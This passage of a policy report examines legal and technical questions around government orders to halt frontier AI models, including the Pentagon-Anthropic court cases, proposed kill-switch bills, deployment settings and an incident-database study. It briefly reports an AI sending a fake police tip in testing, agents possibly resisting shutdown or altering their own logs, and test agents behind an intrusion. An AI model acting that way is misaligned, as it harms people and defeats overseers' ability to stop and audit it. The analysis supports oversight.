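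Lin concluded that the law Hegseth had used applies to sabotage by an "adversary" and that Anthropic was not one. She also treated his social media post about contractors as a final decision that a court could review. She did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint or taken any property interest.

**The Washington case** went directly to the D.C. Circuit, which reviews designations under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend the designation, although they thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

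That statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, and that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant. He rejected the speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not the company's opinions. The court found that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by notifying Anthropic promptly and hearing its objections afterwards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, reports that the court justified the haste by citing the Iran war, which began within days of the dispute.

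Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". On the other side, Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

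The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the Constitution. The statutes are worded differently, and Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the courts interpreted the same February events differently. Lin thought the government was punishing a critic and had no emergency, while Katsas saw a failed negotiation and an urgent need. Lin's view of the motive seems better supported, given what officials wrote at the time. Katsas has a fair point about urgency, because the country went to war the day after the first announcements.

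For now, Lin's injunction blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force, so military contractors still can't use Claude in their Pentagon work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

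### What the Pentagon cases mean for a halt

Neither designation took Claude off the market. The Pentagon was acting mainly as a customer, and Lin accepted that it could choose any AI supplier. An official who halts a model is regulating what a company sells to everyone else, so a court should expect a stronger justification. Reading the September decision as approval for halting a commercial model would be a mistake.

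Some of the decision's reasoning could still apply to a halt order. The AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's own draft would all send disputes to federal courts in Washington, where D.C. Circuit decisions are binding. The supply-chain statute lets an official delay notice when an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, and the majority accepted the Pentagon's use of that power. The government would cite the case to defend a halt, while the company would argue from *Hesai*, which the same court decided five weeks earlier, that a vague reference to national security isn't enough.

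Lin's treatment of Hegseth's post would help a company that receives a halt order by phone or on social media. If the message was a definite command, the official could not avoid review merely by skipping the formalities. A company would find it much harder to challenge a request it had accepted, like the one to delay GPT-5.6.

Lin's final ruling took 171 days, and the D.C. Circuit's took 200 on an expedited schedule. The June halt ended long before either court could have ruled on it. For a fast-moving product, the important decision is therefore whether a judge suspends the order at the start, which Anthropic secured in California but not in Washington.

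### A halt law that could survive

Congress would do best to grant the halt power explicitly, in a law written for frontier models. Both Pentagon cases depended heavily on a few words in a statute. An explicit grant would remove the company's most promising argument, that officials are stretching an old law.

The law should base halt orders on a dangerous capability or action and apply the same test to every developer. An order would then not target opinions, where a company's free speech argument is strongest, and a general rule is hard to attack as a bill of attainder. But the Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's output is protected speech, and a company could still argue that an order about a model's answers on pathogens regulates content.

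Officials should have to write down their evidence before or when they issue the order, and explain why a milder step would not work. The supply-chain statute already requires a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". A record made at the time is also the best defence against a claim of retaliation, and the Pentagon's four-page memo was a very poor defence against such a claim in California. Officials need access to the facts to write a good record, and Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence a stop depends on.

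The first order should last only a short time. The surface-mining law is a good model because it requires a decision on temporary relief within five days and lets an order lapse after 30 days without a hearing. The company should get the unclassified evidence along with the order. Requiring the government to ask a judge for an extension would help with due process. It would also meet most of the *Freedman* rules if a court decided that holding back a model was a prior restraint. The FRONTIER Act's limits on early court review are riskier.

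The government probably wouldn't owe a developer compensation for a brief halt. No court has ruled on how long a halt could last before compensation was due, and a model loses value much faster than the Lake Tahoe land in Tahoe-Sierra, the Supreme Court case on temporary building bans.

The hardest open question is how much proof officials need that a model will do something it has not done yet. *Hodel* and the food case involved dangers that inspectors already knew how to recognise. A judge reviewing a halt order might have one worrying test result and the developer's claim that rival models can do the same thing, with no agreed standard for weighing one against the other.

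## Whether a halted model actually stops

A court can uphold a halt order while copies of the model keep running. Companies run many copies of a frontier model on many servers and connect it to software that acts on other people's systems. The effect of a halt order therefore depends mainly on where the model runs and who controls the machines.

### From the order to the last copy

If the secretary of homeland security orders a developer to shut down a model under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer first has to confirm that the order is genuine, because anyone who could fake one could disable a competitor's product or a hospital's software. Perez argues that companies should authenticate every stop command and check that the sender has the authority to give it. The June demand first reached Anthropic by phone, and a phone call is hard to authenticate.

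The company then needs a list of everywhere the model is running, including the public app, the copies that business customers reach through their own software, test versions and whatever the staff are using. The list can be long. The OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face breach involved about 1,200 agents. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI is on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that "You'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. The problem is smaller for a single frontier model, which is usually far too big for a phone. But a developer may not know which of its customers have built agents on the model, or what those agents can reach.

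The next step is to cut access. Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt a running agent, and none of them stops everything.

| Where to act | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | The company using the agent | Work through any connection left open |
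| The server running the agent's program | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider | The model, for everyone else who uses it |
| The servers running the model | The developer | The agent's program, with tasks already under way |
| The chips | The chipmaker or a regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover buying them |
| The power supply | A utility or data centre | Anything the agent has already set off elsewhere |

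No law in his survey names the servers, the chips or the power supply as places to intervene. The Kill Switch Act's actions range from suspending one account to a full shutdown, but the bill does not specify their order. If the developer cuts off the model first, a customer's program could be left partway through a task with no instructions for finishing it.

### Agents in the middle of a task

A chatbot that loses its model just stops answering, but an agent might be halfway through moving money between accounts or rewriting a database. Chemical plants have a similar problem, because an abrupt stop can cause the leak that operators are trying to prevent. The law requires plants to shut down safely, and trained operators do it in a planned sequence. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to halt in a "safe state", but Perez notes that it never defines one.

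Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has done. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) describes an Anthropic report from October about unintended behaviour during internal testing. In one case, Claude sent a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, and switching Claude off afterwards would not have recalled it.

Perez would deal with some of this by delaying when an agent's actions become final. A bank could hold an agent's transfer before settling it, and a database could keep deleted records recoverable for a while. He would limit delays to actions that could do enough harm to justify them, which seems right, since delaying every action would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

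A sufficiently capable agent might also resist being stopped, so the means of stopping it should work without its cooperation.

### Hospitals, defenders and small firms

A sudden halt can hurt people too. A hospital that uses a model to sort emergency patients would need another method within minutes. The Kill Switch Act would require the Department of Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. One of the bill's milder options is to fall back on an earlier version of the model, which is convenient, but that version may share the fault that led to the order. The bill also mentions a separate backup system, which would be less likely to have the same fault.

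American rules already make hospitals, banks and power companies plan for outages, but according to Perez, none requires them to be able to operate without AI. He proposes a duty to maintain a minimum level of service, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing, with separate rules for each industry. Keeping staff trained for a system they rarely use would be expensive, but it would probably be worth it for emergency care, because models also go offline through ordinary faults.

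Small businesses might have the most trouble with a halt. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that large companies can afford to use a range of models, while smaller ones are more likely to depend on the same few. Gary Barlet of Illumio warned that a halt could disrupt work overnight if officials used the power too aggressively or without clear standards. Both work for companies that sell security products, so they have some interest in customers worrying about this, but the concern is reasonable.

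A narrower order would do less damage. Officials could, for example, keep a model available to a small group of cyber defenders while closing it to everyone else. But that would require the company to tell its users apart, which Anthropic could not do in June.

### Where the model runs

The same order would have very different effects on six kinds of deployment.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What an order to the developer could miss | How officials could check |
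|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | The developer | Tasks that agents have already started | Try to use the model, then inspect the servers |
| Several cloud firms | The developer and each firm | A copy that one firm overlooks | Get confirmation from every firm |
| Only inside the developer | The developer | Copies kept by research teams | Inspect the company and talk to staff |
| A classified government system | The agency | The whole installation | Send inspectors with security clearance |
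| Servers abroad | Whoever runs them | Copies run by a foreign company | Ask the foreign government for help |
| Open weights | Everyone who has a copy | Almost every copy | No complete check exists |

**The developer's own servers** are the easiest case. In June, Anthropic's users lost access less than five hours after the written order arrived.

**Cloud hosting** involves other companies, which may not have received the order. Perez reads the Kill Switch Act as addressed to whoever operates the model, not the firms that supply the computing. A cloud firm that sells access to the model might still be covered if it earned enough from those sales. Perez compares the coordination problem to containing the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together voluntarily, so nobody could compel a member who disagreed.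 Congress could instead require developers to include in every hosting contract a duty for the host to stop running the model when notified.

**Internal models** are fairly easy to stop, because one company controls all the copies, but very hard for outsiders to monitor. Customers would notice if a withdrawn public model came back, but only staff would notice if an internal one did. A "pause" can also be partial. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stronger security controls, and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it. Mehta suggests writing response plans in advance, with steps such as isolating a network or revoking access, and assigning them to groups independent of the lab that had the problem.

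**Classified systems** are out of the developer's reach. Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, so an order to Anthropic would have no effect there. The agency would have to switch the model off itself, possibly at several sites, and Congress would largely depend on the agency's word that it had. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Oregon's governor in September ordered new safeguards for buying AI, including consideration of a kill switch for certain systems. A federal agency could ask for a kill switch in its own contracts with suppliers.

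**Servers abroad** are a problem mainly when a foreign company runs them. An American developer has to obey an American order wherever its servers are. The Kill Switch Act would let the department investigate outside the country, but only "consistent with applicable law". Courts have disagreed about orders with worldwide effect. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that made Google remove search results worldwide, while the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a different case. Both cases concerned search results, so they are only a rough guide to how a court would treat an order to halt a model.

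**Open-weight models** are the hardest to stop. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. An order could make the developer close its own service and take down the download page, but it could not recall copies that other people have saved or modified. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a shutdown capability only for the model and those derivatives that the developer still controlled. The Kill Switch Act directs the department to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definition of a covered system, but a new definition would not recall existing copies. Realistically, officials who want to stop an open-weight model have to do so before the developer publishes it.

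### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez tried to measure this with the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported AI harms and near misses. He used the May 2026 version, which had 1,480 incidents, and set aside 80 to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately coded the other 1,400. For each incident, they read the database's summary and up to eight reports, then recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements partly by rules he had fixed in advance and partly by judging cases himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

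| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal authority to require it | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had built the technology | 126 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. The figure is high partly because a withdrawal after the harm is over does not count as a stop. For example, the study records no stop for a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies' own decisions accounted for 76, agencies for 58 and courts for 41, while platforms and cloud providers cut off another 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, accounted for the other 32.

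Legal authority was the missing element in 80% of the 632 cases where a stop was possible but absent. This supports the idea that Congress mostly needs to give somebody the power to act. The result reverses for agentic systems, which the study defines as those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. For these systems, technology was missing in 30 of the cases and legal authority in five. Agentic systems were also stopped more often overall, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for non-agentic tools.

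The reversal is consistent with the difficulty of stopping an agent mid-task, but it is weak evidence about frontier models because few of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, the subject of most of the 2026 proposals. Fifteen involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents.

Perez lists several limitations. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevents harm seldom gets reported. The two models agreed in just 60% of cases on whether a stop was feasible, and their labels for a system's autonomy were less reliable than their labels for what stopped it. He also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

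The most important limitation is that the 80% figure depends heavily on one coding choice, as Perez acknowledges. His rules automatically counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as missing a law, on the theory that the main gap was a duty to take the content down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all of those moved to the technical column, the split would be 257 legal to 375 technical, and the main finding would no longer hold. That test is much harsher than any Perez ran. When he recoded a smaller group, the legal share stayed at 68% or higher. Still, the safest reading is that harmful systems usually keep running, and that a halt law should provide both the authority to stop them and a duty to build the means to do so, as the Kill Switch Act does.

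### What a $20 million fine is worth

The Kill Switch Act's largest fine, for defying an emergency order, is $20 million a day. Take a developer whose revenue is running at $65 billion a year:

$65 billion ÷ 365 = about $178 million a day

The maximum daily fine is about 11% of the company's daily revenue. Defying the order for 30 days would cost the company at most $600 million in fines, while it would take in about $5.3 billion, so it seems the company could pay the fines as a cost of staying open.

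The comparison leaves out that an order would normally cover only one model, so the company would keep its revenue from the others. It also leaves out what the company pays for the computing that the model uses. The amount at stake is therefore the halted model's revenue minus its running costs. If the company kept 40 cents of each dollar after those costs, defying the order would be worth about $28 million a day for a model that brought in 40% of revenue, which is still more than the fine, and about $18 million for one that brought in 25%, which is slightly less.

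Other consequences could matter more than the fine. The department could ask the Attorney General to go to court, and a company that disobeyed a judge would risk contempt. Customers and cloud hosts might leave a developer that was openly breaking the law, and anyone the model then injured would have a much stronger case against it. Executives would probably take the FRONTIER Act's prison terms for wilful violations more seriously than either bill's fines.

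The bill's text, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, also weakens the fine. The $20 million is a ceiling, and the department can impose a fine only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so nobody would pay anything during the first hours of an emergency. Another clause says that a violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose shutdown tool missed a thousand copies of a model could argue that it had a month to find them. The clause makes sense for paperwork, but Congress should exclude emergency orders from it.

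A flat fine also doesn't suit companies of different sizes. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so the same maximum daily fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A percentage would be fairer. The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.95 billion for the larger company, equal to about 97 days of fines at the American maximum.

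### Checking that the model is off

Officials would verify a shutdown under the Kill Switch Act through audits, operating data or inspections. For a public model, the simplest check is to try using it, but that would not reveal a copy still running for staff or one large customer. Operating data would help detect such a copy, though that data comes from the company.

Regulators have had this problem before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. A 2024 court order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was similar. Perez notes that both orders relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted everything, because outsiders cannot easily confirm that no copy of a model remains.

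The Kill Switch Act makes the company keep the model's weights because investigators need them to work out what happened. This makes a halt harder to verify than a deletion in one respect, because a company that still has the weights can restart the model hours after passing an inspection. An order that lasts for weeks therefore needs repeated checks. The bill requires verification after the company confirms compliance but does not schedule any later visits, although the department could use its general power to investigate.

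People inside the company could help detect a halted model that is secretly still running. California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which could include such a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let independent evaluators work inside their labs with employee-level access and a right to publish. Those evaluators would be well placed to notice a restart, but the promise is voluntary.

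Some researchers propose chips that run only while they hold a licence, which a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically. A halted model would lose its hardware when the licence expired. But whoever renewed the licences would have great power over every customer using those chips, and a missed renewal could shut down harmless services.

Cutting the power can also corrupt the logs that investigators want, and an agent with access to its own records can change them. Perez recommends keeping essential records in a separate place that the agent cannot reach.

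### Speed

Legal orders were slow compared with the incidents of 2026. In July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI traced them to its own test four days later. Until then, officials would not have known which company to order to halt its model. The Kill Switch Act's 15-day reporting deadline is longer than those four days. The Stop Rogue AI Act, another bill that ITPro describes, is aimed partly at the problem of identifying agents. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling them. Its Democratic sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, complains that nobody can currently see agents moving through a network or verify who built them.

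Bill Gates has called a kill switch "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring instead, according to FOX 13 Seattle. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supports switches under human control. Someone has to notice a problem before pressing a switch, so the two men disagree less than it seems. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants companies to hold the switch and the government to stay away from it. Companies can act faster than the government, and under the Kill Switch Act they would still operate the controls. But if only the company may decide to use the switch, it will stay unused when the company decides its model is safe and officials disagree.

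Monitoring software and the people closest to the problem have to handle its first minutes. A government order is more useful over the following days.

### Turning it back on

Perez found no law in force that specifies who may allow a halted AI system back into service, or on what evidence. The Kill Switch Act does not cover this either, but the FRONTIER Act would require every order to state the conditions for lifting it. He recommends that an order also name who can certify that the developer has met those conditions. That person should not work for the developer, and would need enough access to test the repair directly rather than rely on a written account.

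Restoring access gradually is safer than restoring it to everyone at once, since a small group of users can reveal a failed fix before it affects millions. If a customer's agent stopped halfway through a batch of payments, the customer also has to compare the agent's records with the bank's before restarting it, or the agent may pay the same bills twice.
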